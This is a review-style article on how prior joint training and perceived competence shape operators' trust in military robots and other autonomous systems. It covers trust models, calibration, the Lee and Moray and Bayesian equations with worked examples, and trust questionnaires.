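# Human trust in autonomous systems: the role of prior joint training and perceived competence

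## What trust in an autonomous system is

People who work with drones, robots and other partly autonomous machines have to decide how much to rely on them. Researchers have studied that decision as "trust in automation" since at least the 1970s, and armed forces have taken up the subject as they buy more of these machines. The decision may depend on whether the operator and machine trained together before the mission, and on how competent the operator thinks the machine is. Both factors are important to an army because it can influence them.

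A Marine squad leader must decide whether to send a fire team, usually four Marines, across a courtyard and into a building that a small robot has just searched for people. He was coordinating with neighbouring units during the search and only glanced now and then at the robot's camera feed. If the robot missed somebody, Marines may die. If he ignores the search, his Marines must clear the building as they would have without the robot. Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020), in *This is my robot*, built a field experiment around a decision like this one.

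### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) still uses this definition word for word. Uncertainty and vulnerability are both important to it. A squad leader who sends a robot to search a building would have no need to trust it if he could see through the walls, and he would have little reason to care if nobody could come to harm inside.

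A squad leader who sends his fire team on the basis of a robot's search is relying on the robot, whatever he thinks of it. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so many things can come between them. An operator may trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a squad leader who thinks poorly of the robot may still send the team because his commander wants the building in five minutes.

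Management scholars had noticed the same gap in relationships between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness is an intention, which comes one step after Lee and See's attitude in the sequence. *Trust Us*, a short paper on trust in AI, joins the two definitions by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. On that account, two squad leaders who think equally well of the robot could act differently because one expects an empty village and the other a defended one.

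The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour matters because researchers often don't measure the two separately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions as a sign of both well-judged trust and well-judged reliance. That count measures reliance, but it doesn't show whether an operator trusted the system or was in a hurry, so many studies add a questionnaire.

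Trust and reliance tend to go together, perhaps more closely with machines than with people. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. It was the same controller in both cases. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to hand over control when participants thought they were dealing with the machine.

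### Calibration, bias and aversion

The aim is calibrated trust rather than more trust. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, what matters is whether people's trust and reliance track what the system can do under the conditions they meet. Suppose the robot finds people in open rooms nearly every time but cannot open a closed door. A squad leader with calibrated trust treats the open rooms as searched and tells his Marines to expect anything behind the closed doors.

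Overtrust is trust beyond what the system's performance warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the system's performance warrants. Their example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. An operator in the same body of fieldwork, by Zuboff in the 1980s, explained that he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable away from these signs, which computerisation had taken away.

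Well-calibrated trust requires more than the right overall level. If one robot misses one hidden person in twenty and another misses one in three, a squad leader who trusts them about equally shows what Lee and See call poor resolution. They also say trust should be specific to particular functions, such as searching open rooms or behind closed doors, and should change with conditions, falling when dust in the hallway blocks the camera. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* takes a stricter definition from the older automation literature, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. By that standard, someone who trusts every robot completely is right about an excellent one only by luck.

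Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes. Automation bias is a pattern of behaviour that resembles overtrust. It means following a system's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reports a simulator study that tested 25 pilots for both errors. The pilots missed 55 percent of the automation failures, such as wrong entries, that came without a warning. When a false alert announced an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although its other readings were normal. This does not show that they all fully trusted the alert, because a pilot who half-doubted it might still have judged that ignoring a real fire would be the worse mistake. Like many other works, *Trusted Partners* also uses "automation bias" for excessive trust in general, which blurs the distinction between the attitude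 and the behaviour.

Algorithm aversion, the reverse, is rejecting a system's output despite knowing it is more accurate than the alternative. Konaev and colleagues note that people still prefer human forecasts in tasks where algorithms generally do better. The squad leader would show algorithm aversion if he sent a Marine to look through the window after seeing trials in which the robot missed fewer people than a Marine did. If he had not seen the trials, his refusal to rely on the robot would be ordinary undertrust, and showing him the results might correct it. People's stated preferences do not reliably predict whether they will reject a system's help. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rejected help from automated aids more often than help from humans, even though they said they preferred automated help.

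### The grounds of trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman condensed many earlier explanations of why one person trusts another into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, and it does not carry over to other domains. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with the figures but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is the trusted person's wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any personal gain. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A lack of any of the three can undermine trust. For example, a kind mentor who doesn't understand the company can damage a junior colleague's career.

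Perceived competence is the operator's judgement of how well a system can do the task. In Mayer and colleagues' scheme, this is ability as the trusting party perceives it, and trust depends on that perception, which may differ from the system's actual ability.

Benevolence and integrity are hard to attribute to a machine. The 1995 definition covers parties that people perceive as acting of their own will, and a robot has no good will toward anyone. Lee and See therefore recast the grounds for trust as kinds of information about the automation. Performance is what the system does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. They pair performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence, though any good will belongs to the designers. Our squad leader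 would want to know how many hidden people the robot found in earlier searches, whether it looks for heat, movement or shapes, and whether its makers meant it to find people at all or only to inspect suspected bombs.

Perceived competence belongs mostly under performance, but the two schemes treat reliability differently. Lee and See count it as performance. Mayer and colleagues, discussing an earlier list that names competence and reliability separately, say that unreliability would damage perceived integrity. If a robot searches very well on most days but fails on others for no visible reason, the failures lower its perceived performance under the first scheme and something closer to its perceived integrity under the second. Researchers who ask soldiers whether a robot is reliable may therefore be asking about more than competence.

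Operators also infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who has never watched the robot search can estimate its competence from a description of its sensors, and someone who has watched it fifty times may work out roughly how it operates. Drawing on research on trust between people, Lee and See add that trust can be quite stable when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. If that holds for machines, an operator who knows a robot only by its success rate may quickly lose trust in it when it fails.

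### Which part of trust training can change

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies to examine why trust in automation varies from person to person and moment to moment. The studies, reported in 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, all involved people using an automated system to reach a goal. Hoff and Bashir sorted the variation into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

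Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation before they encounter any particular system. Age, culture and personality influence it. In one global survey of 18,000 adults that Konaev and colleagues cite, 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. People who are more inclined to trust automation can also be better at catching its failures. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See report, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent.

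Situational trust is a person's trust in a system at a particular moment. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists several influences on a driver's situational trust: self-confidence, the manoeuvre, the light and weather, and how the car is behaving. For a squad leader, comparable influences include fatigue, enemy fire and how many other tasks he is handling.

Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a system, and training mainly affects this part of trust. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes learned trust as a changing mental model of how the system behaves, which the operator uses to predict what it will do. Reputation and first-hand use both shape this model. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* accordingly divides learned trust into initial learned trust, which a person brings to the first encounter, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during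 use.

Training may also affect the other parts of trust to some extent. Rehearsal may leave a squad leader more confident and less overloaded on the day, which would change his situational trust. Disposition is harder to shift in the weeks before a deployment, although Lee and See mention a study in which pilots, long accustomed to automation, trusted it more than students did. Training can raise or lower trust. According to Konaev and colleagues, users who learn a system's normal reliability can become less complacent, but familiarity can also lead them to rely on it too much. Whether a rise in trust after training is an improvement therefore depends on how much users trusted the system before and how good the system is.

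### Automation, autonomy and teaming

Most of the research behind these frameworks was on automated systems, and autonomous ones may be different. In the US defence definitions that Yurkovich and colleagues quote, automated systems follow "prescriptive rules that allow for no deviations", while autonomous systems follow broad rules and can depart from a baseline. For example, a robot that drives a fixed path through a building and photographs each room is automated. One that chooses its own path and returns to a room where something moved is closer to being autonomous.

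Automation and autonomy are not sharply divided. Michael Mayer of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (not the Mayer of the 1995 paper) suggests in *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023) that they are better seen as a continuum, and observes that people start to regard autonomous functions as mere automation once they are comfortable with them. The difference still matters for trust, because competence is harder to judge in a more autonomous machine and the judgement matters more. Past performance is a good guide to a machine that will do the same thing again, but a weaker guide to one that may do something new in the next building. The operator therefore has to rely more on process (how the machine chooses) and purpose (what its designers meant it to choose).

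A human can work with an autonomous system as its supervisor or as its teammate. A supervisor sets the system's tasks, watches it carry them out and keeps the safety-critical decisions, including the use of lethal force. In a human-autonomy team, people and the system have distinct roles that depend on each other, and the system fills a place that would otherwise need a person. Fout and Ploski (2018), two Marine officers writing at the Naval Postgraduate School, draw the same contrast between interdependent teammates and a human operating a robot. A human teammate can easily slip back into directing the system. Yurkovich and colleagues argue that if the human has to make all of a robot's small choices as it moves with a squad, such as its place in the formation, its speed and whether to avoid an obstacle, the human soon becomes a "controller" and the team no longer serves its purpose.

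An autonomous system can work under close supervision, and calling it a teammate does not make it capable. But working with it as a teammate requires more trust. Lee and See say that trust replaces supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. A squad leader is in this position when he is attending to something else and the robot is out of sight.

### Three meanings of "training with the system"

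"Prior joint training" covers three activities that ought to affect trust in different ways. *NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming*, a Naval Postgraduate School news item about the Marine experiment, describes Marines "training with the robot" and, within a few paragraphs, Marines who "trained" it.

**Being told about the system** includes briefings, manuals and the stories soldiers pass on. Initial trust comes from this information. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* explains that people who know of a self-driving car but have not used it can rely only on a general disposition and second-hand information. Such information can change behaviour whether or not it is true. In work that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, and gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

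In joint training in the strict sense, the operator and the system practise the task together before deployment, each in its own role. The operator sees first-hand what the system does, including how it fails if the exercise is hard enough to make it fail. Michael Mayer thinks such exercises could be an important part of calibrating trust. He cites a caution from the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks that the setting may matter, since a low-risk session in basic training differs from a simulated battlefield. A squad that has only seen a robot search well-lit, empty rooms has not learned how it performs in dark or occupied ones. Roff and Danks also suggest giving each unit a "liaison officer" who works closely with the system, so that the others can base their trust on the officer's. Only the officer would then have practised with the system, and the rest of the unit would rely on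 the officer's account.

**Shaping the system's behaviour** goes further because it changes the machine as well as the human. In interactive machine learning, the user guides the system as it develops, for example by demonstrating a task, rewarding good attempts or choosing among several versions. Yurkovich and colleagues cite a study by Gutzwiller and Reeder in which users repeatedly picked the version they liked best for further development, and trusted the results more. There are at least three possible reasons: the system may have become better at the job, the users may have learned to predict it, or they may have valued it more because they helped to make it, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. Only the first two are grounds for trusting the system, and the IKEA effect could just as easily produce overtrust.

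Real training programmes mix these activities, and some fit none of them neatly. In the Marine experiment, both groups steered a simulated robot through a video game to learn what it could do, and the researchers told one group that their play was also teaching the robot. Steering a robot shows a Marine how fast it turns and what its camera can see, but not how it behaves when nobody is steering, which he has to judge when he sends the fire team.

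## Theories of how practice and competence produce trust

A squad leader who has worked with a search robot for a week knows roughly what to expect of it. He sends it into a building, predicts that it will find anybody in the open rooms, and later learns whether it did. If the robot missed someone, he revises his mental model of it. He may decide that the robot is worse than he thought, or only that it cannot see behind furniture. Most theories of how trust develops include some version of this cycle of prediction and revision. They differ on how much each new result changes trust, and therefore on what joint training can achieve.

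### Predict, observe, revise

Control engineers have a precise version of the loop, and Sheridan (2019), in *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation*, proposed using it as a model of trust. Some controllers contain an internal model of the machine they control. They use it to predict the machine's next output, measure the real output, and correct the model by a fraction of the difference:

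new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observed result − predicted result)

The gain is the fraction of the prediction error used to correct an estimate. In the Kalman estimator, a standard tool, the gain is high while the estimate is uncertain and low when the measurements are noisy. In the analogy to trust, the operator takes the controller's place, and the internal model becomes the operator's mental model of the robot. Practice improves that model, and trust changes when the robot does something the operator did not predict.

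A failure that the operator expected should then reduce trust only slightly. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found some support for this in earlier experiments. Faults lowered trust when people knew little about them beforehand, but not necessarily when people expected them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter as much as reliability. If so, a robot that always fails at closed doors is easier to trust than one that fails equally often for no visible reason.

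Researchers have to fit equations to people's trust ratings to find out how large the gain is for real operators, since none of the above establishes its size.

### Lee and Moray's equation

John Lee, later of Lee and See, and Neville Moray published an early and influential equation in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with manual or automatic control of two pumps and a heater. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. A pump failed on a single trial on one day and on every trial of another. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give the form of the equation, with the last term written here as e(t):

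Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + e(t)

The current trial is t, and t−1 is the previous one. The first term carries over a share, φ₁, of the previous trial's trust. Performance is the plant's output, and A₁ sets how much good output on this trial raises trust. Fault records the pump failure, and A₂, which we expect to be negative, sets how much the failure lowers trust. The terms containing φ₂ and φ₃ add separate effects for the previous trial's output and fault. If φ₂ is negative, for example, good output on the previous trial offsets the effect of good output on this one, so trust responds more to improvement than to steady quality. The last term, e(t), is the variation in trust that the other terms don't explain.

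Suppose, for illustration, that φ₁ is 0.8, and ignore the lagged terms. If a fault lowers trust by two points, trust is still 1.6 points lower on the next trial, 1.3 on the one after, and about one point on the third. The effect shrinks by a fifth with each trial. If practice leaves one operator three points more trusting than another, and both then have identical experiences, the gap shrinks to about a third of a point after ten trials. A new fault lowers both operators' trust by the same amount, so in this model joint training raises trust temporarily but does not protect it against later failures.

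Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe a mild rise in trust ratings while the pump was reliable and a large drop after the faults. But Lewis and colleagues report that when the fault continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then slowly recovered, even though the pump was still failing. The equation can account for the recovery if participants learned to work around the pump and the plant's output improved. Sheridan's loop suggests that trust could also have recovered because by the sixth trial participants expected the pump to fail.

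The instructions may also have made the trust ratings depend on performance more than trust normally does. Dekarske and colleagues point out that Lee and Moray told participants they would assess "the plant's performance" on four criteria, including trust.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports further experiments with the plant, in which operators' use of the automatic pump controllers depended on both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Together with each person's general bias for or against automation, trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. This complicates the case for practice, because an operator who trains with a robot may also get better at doing the job without it, so his trust could rise while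 his reliance falls. Lewis and colleagues caution, however, that a later study with a higher level of automation did not reproduce the pattern of people handing over control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence.

### Counting successes and failures

A Bayesian model starts with a belief and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. In the simplest Bayesian model of trust, the operator keeps two counts, *a* for successes and *b* for failures:

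trust = a / (a + b)

The counts start above zero because people bring some expectation to the first run. For example, an operator might start at a = 2 and b = 2, as if he had already seen the robot succeed twice and fail twice, which puts his trust at 2/4, or 0.50. If the robot then succeeds in nine of ten practice runs, a rises to 11, b to 3 and trust to 11/14, or 0.79. If it fails twice on the mission, b rises to 5 and trust falls to 11/16, or 0.69. An operator who started at the same point but had no practice would drop from 0.50 to 2/6, or 0.33, after the same two failures.

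Practice has raised the first operator's trust and also made it harder to move. The two failures cost him 0.10 and cost the other operator 0.17. Rearranging the formula shows why. If x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

new trust = old trust + (x − old trust) / (a + b + 1)

This is the control engineer's loop again, with a gain of 1/(a + b + 1), which is 1/5 on the unpractised operator's first run and 1/15 on the practised operator's first mission. Lee and Moray's equation has no gain that shrinks with practice, so the two models make different predictions about whether practice protects trust.

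In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) compared their model of trust with a version of Lee and Moray's equation. They used data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, and who rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones' threat alerts were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Their model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1, with mean a/(a + b). Each success raises a and each failure raises b, and the two amounts can differ. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 38 people at a time and predicted the remaining person's ratings, using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for the version of Lee and Moray's equation, which used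 only the drones' performance.

Guo and Yang attribute part of the difference to the shrinking gain. Most people's trust fluctuated at first and then settled, as the counting model implies. This is reasonable evidence that experience steadies trust within an hour of simulated work, but it does not show that trust stays steady when people move from a training area to a battlefield weeks later.

For most participants a failure counted for more than a success. If each failure in the worked example counts double, the practised operator falls from 0.73 to 0.58 and the unpractised one from 0.50 to 0.25, so practice still helps. The longer-term consequence is less welcome. Guo and Yang show that if the system's reliability is r, and a success and a failure add w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>f</sub> to the counts, trust eventually settles at

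r w<sub>s</sub> / (r w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r) w<sub>f</sub>)

With failures counting double, trust in a system that is right 70 percent of the time settles at about 0.54, however long the operator practises. Stable trust need not be calibrated trust. (One should not lean too hard on the exact gap, since a rating of 0.54 on a trust scale may not mean that the person expects 54 successes in 100.)

The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators" because their trust kept rising and falling, and another "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. More practice of the same kind would probably do little to raise their trust.

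### What joint training should do

The counting model's predictions about joint training depend on what happens in practice. Every operator in this table starts at a = 2 and b = 2, and each success or failure counts once.

| Successes in practice | Trust before the mission | Trust after two mission failures |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 out of 10 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 5 out of 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
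| 9 out of 10 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Practice raises trust when the robot does better than the operator expected and lowers it when the robot does worse. If the operator expected the robot to succeed half the time and it succeeds in five of ten attempts, practice leaves the level of trust unchanged but makes it steadier. An experimenter who measured trust only before the mission would miss this effect.

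The situation in the last row is dangerous when practice is easier than the field. Suppose the ten practice runs were in well-lit, empty buildings, and the robot is right only 70 percent of the time in the field. The operator starts field work with a trust of 0.86. Two failures at the outset would lower it only to 0.75, still above the robot's true rate. If the robot instead performs at its true rate from the first field run, he will need 30 runs on average to come within 0.05 of that rate. An operator with no practice starts further from it, at 0.50, but needs only 12 runs. The practiced operator adjusts more slowly because the easy runs made him confident in a wrong estimate.

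Steady trust is therefore useful only if practice was representative of the mission. A system that is right 90 percent of the time will fail twice in a row in about one in a hundred pairs of runs, if the runs are independent. An operator who sees this on his first mission may have been unlucky, in which case he should keep most of his trust. Or the mission may differ from practice in some way that matters, in which case he should lose trust faster than the formula allows. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that the system's ability is constant, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation of their model. They also assume that the operator learns at once whether the system succeeded, but a squad leader may not find out if the robot reports that a room is empty and nobody checks.

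Good practice can help with the first problem by giving the operator more than one pair of counts, perhaps one for open rooms and another for closed rooms. A failure in a closed room then lowers his trust in the robot's search of closed rooms but not elsewhere. To learn this distinction, he needs to see both kinds of room in training, even if the robot's overall success rate is high.

Real people also weigh failures by their consequences. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and correct advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. If the same holds for robots, a robot that misses a person in an exercise, where nobody gets hurt, may lose less trust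 than one that does so on a mission. Practice would then leave operators less prepared for failure than the number of failures they saw would suggest.

The order of successes and failures also matters, but the simple model gives a failure on the first day of practice the same effect as one on the last. Dekarske and colleagues tested 80 people online, who searched a grid for odd circles alongside software agents that reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of what they found. Among people who met agents of different ability in quick succession, a model that included the order of events predicted the next trust rating moderately better than one that ignored it. The researchers suspect that recent experience affects trust more than earlier experience does. One could add this to the counting model by shrinking both counts by, say, a tenth before each run. Their total would then never rise much above ten,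 which would limit how steady practice could make anyone's trust.

Other researchers have tried to fix Lee and Moray's framework. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) presents a model that switches between several linear equations, so that good and bad performance can affect trust differently while each equation stays easy to interpret.

### Can trust be more than a forecast?

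The model treats a/(a + b) as trust, though strictly it is perceived competence. In 2018 Roff and Danks asked whether a forecast of success is enough when the system is an autonomous weapon. People can trust almost any tool in the sense of finding it predictable. Roff and Danks contrast this with a deeper trust, the kind people have in one another, which depends on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions.

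Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will adapt to the changing conditions of war, and so will be too unpredictable for the first kind of trust. Soldiers therefore need the second kind, but the usual ways of buying weapons, training with them and deploying them give soldiers no chance to develop it. In the terms of the counting model, Roff and Danks deny that the weapon has one fixed success rate for the operator to learn.

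A sceptic can accept this premise but reject the conclusion, because knowing a robot's dispositions is also a way to predict its behaviour, only a more general one. A squad leader who knows that his robot stops and asks whenever its camera is obscured can predict what it will do in a building that neither of them has seen, without thinking that it has values. On this view, Roff and Danks have shown that operators should predict behaviour across conditions instead of a single rate, which is a good reason to vary training but doesn't establish a second kind of trust.

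The evidence does not settle whether trust depends on more than the automation's performance. Lewis and colleagues observe that trust is worth adding to a theory of reliance only if it improves on predictions made from performance alone. Support for other influences, such as knowledge of a system's purpose, had mostly come from correlations between questionnaire answers and use. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) adds further possible influences, including familiarity, which he treats as a fact about the user's past experience, separate from the system's statistical reliability. He offers familiarity as a hypothesis, without data.

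### Operators as animal handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) treats familiarity as central to trust and proposes that soldiers should work with opaque AI systems as handlers work with military dogs. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind or be certain what it will do, but he trusts it because he has trained with it and has a sense of when it is likely to misbehave. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

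Wood concludes from this that handlers should be present while the AI system is being trained, well before the finished product reaches their unit. They should learn what data it trains on and which mistakes it makes, and should try to trick or break it. In the field they decide whether conditions are safe enough to "take off the leash", and they answer for the result. Afterwards they take part in repairs and have a say in retraining. This goes beyond joint training in the strict sense. It would also guard against overconfidence after the ten easy successes, because a handler who has spent weeks trying to make the robot fail is unlikely to believe that it never fails.

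Wood also questions whether a single number can represent trust. Following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he distinguishes between trusting something as capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. A weapon might hit vehicles reliably without ever checking for civilians, while a more restrained one would strike less often. Someone would have to decide whether a withheld strike counts as a success before counting either weapon's successes.

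The proposal is a philosophical argument, which Wood supports with examples rather than a trial. A feel for a system can also be wrong, and Wood concedes that trusting a familiar pet may not be enough to make its owner good at predicting what it will do, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, use the same comparison as a warning. A person who imagines a search robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, has a mental model that does not match the robot's simple cycle of observing and acting. Wood wants handlers to regard the system as a collaborator whether or not it is truly an agent, so the two works disagree about what makes a mental model useful.

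Software raises a harder problem for the analogy, because people can copy it but can't copy a dog's training. If a hundred robots run the same program, what a handler learns from one applies to the others, at least where their sensors and bodies match, and handlers could pool their records. In this respect a robot is easier to get to know than a dog. But as Wood acknowledges, a mistake can also spread across a whole network of machines. Ten copies of a program may well misread the same doorway in the same way, which ten dogs are unlikely to do, so a handler who treats the copies as independent searchers will overtrust the group.

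Copying a program between machines also helps with handlers' attachment to their robots. Wood tells of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that technicians can load into different machines, so that a handler keeps the same partner if a machine is lost.

Updates weaken the analogy more. A dog changes slowly and in front of its handler, whereas Mayer expects that armed forces will be able to "retrain" swarms of small unmanned systems with a few keystrokes. If the practised operator with 11 successes and 3 failures keeps his counts after an update, he has steady trust in a program that no longer exists. If he goes back to 2 and 2, he throws away experience that is probably still relevant. A sensible compromise would be to halve both counts. His trust would stay at 0.79, but two failures would then lower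 it to 0.61 instead of 0.69, so it would respond faster if the system had changed.

No dog handler has to make this adjustment overnight. Wood's rule that handlers take part in retraining would solve the problem where a unit controls its own updates and has time to practise again, but not where a distant office sends new software to the whole fleet at once. The analogy is therefore sound when the software stays the same between training and deployment, and gets weaker with every change the handler has not seen.

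### Enough trust for the task

Many teams will not have time to train as long as a handler does, so Webb and Hunt ask how much trust the task requires. They call this approach trust satisficing, after the term for accepting an option that is good enough. They argue that much research on managing trust has concentrated on repairing it after a failure, through apologies, denials, explanations or promises, and that no one method has proved superior. Under their approach, team members would answer a short survey about their trust in the robot before deployment. Trainers would also explain how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, a step Webb and Hunt call trust priming. The team would also agree on a concept of operations, a plan that sets out which tasks the robot does alone and when a human takes control.

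The plan matters because trust can become insufficient without falling, when a task requires more of it. Mapping an empty building with a slow rover requires little trust, but flying an unreliable drone near civilians requires a lot. For the drone, Webb and Hunt would have a human take more control, which lowers the trust the task requires without changing the operator's opinion of the drone.

The worked example shows why preparation may be better than repair. Suppose a squad leader will use the robot only if his trust is at least 0.60. After two failures, a practised leader is at 0.69 and keeps using it, while an unpractised leader is at 0.33 and stops. Four straight successes would bring the unpractised leader back to 0.60, but he has stopped using the robot, so he will not observe them and revise his prediction. An apology from the robot would not add to the count of successes.

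In an emergency, people often cannot prepare this way and may have to work with robots they have never seen. Webb and Hunt expect such teams to depend on "swift trust", a provisional trust based on, for example, past dealings with the fire service or military branch that supplied the robot.

Sufficient trust can still be misplaced. If the task requires trust of 0.75, the operator with ten easy successes has enough at 0.86, although his robot is right only 70 percent of the time. Webb and Hunt allow for "trust dampening", such as a timely warning that a task may be beyond the robot. But priming can raise or lower trust. They cite an experiment in which telling people different things about a chatbot changed how trustworthy they found it. In the counting model, such a briefing changes a and b without any runs, which helps only if the briefing is accurate. A survey before the mission could identify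 the overconfident operator if somebody compares his answers with the robot's record in conditions like those he is about to face.

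## How trust is measured in defence and teaming studies

A survey before a mission can identify an overconfident squad leader only if his answers reflect how much he trusts the robot. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) counted 30 measures of trust. Sixteen rely on self-reports, nine on behaviour, and the rest on bodily signals. Most often, though, researchers had made up a scale for their own study, typically a single question about how much the participant trusted the system.

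A single question about trust is quick to answer, so Yang and colleagues could ask theirs after each of 40 picture-recognition trials. Most earlier studies had asked about trust once, at the end. But when researchers write their own questions, nobody has checked what the questions measure, and scores are hard to compare between studies.

### The most widely used questionnaire

The best-known questionnaire is a list of 12 statements by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, published in a journal in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, explains where the statements came from. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped sort a long list of words connected with trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. In a third study, participants rated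 how similar 30 of the words were to each other, in 435 pairs. The researchers then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group.

Respondents rate each of the twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". To get a single score, researchers usually reverse the first five ratings by subtracting each from 8, then average all twelve.

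Jian and colleagues based their "proposed" trust scale on students' ratings of words, not of a machine the students had used. They recommended testing it by worsening a system's performance and checking whether both the scores and people's use of the system fell. Many researchers adopted the scale without waiting for that test. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, and showed that it skews answers towards the positive end. A mean of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that soldiers trust a robot. Comparing two groups who filled in the same form is safer because the bias probably raises both scores, although it could hide a difference if both groups score near the top.

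Another weakness is combining trust and distrust items into a single score. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) analysed 503 completed forms from 91 people who had searched for targets alongside an autonomous agent in simulations. The trust and distrust items formed separate groups, and the correlation between them was only 0.56 after reverse scoring. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues also found two groups in an experiment with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems.

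This seems inconsistent with the original study, in which students' ratings for trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. But the students were judging what words mean. "Suspicion" means the opposite of trust, yet a squad leader who has just met a robot may feel neither. If he answers 1 to all twelve statements, his score is (5 × 7 + 7 × 1) / 12, or 3.5, because the five distrust statements are reverse-scored. This is close to the middle of the scale, and a colleague with strong, mixed feelings about the robot could get the same score.

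Wright and colleagues also re-analysed a study in which 20 people worked with an agent under four conditions. People's estimates of the agent's reliability were related to the trust items in all four conditions, but to the distrust items in only one. The trust items may therefore measure something close to perceived competence, and the distrust items something else, perhaps suspicion of the system's purpose. The sample is too small to settle this, but if it is right, a study of joint training that reports only the combined score cannot show which of the two the training changed.

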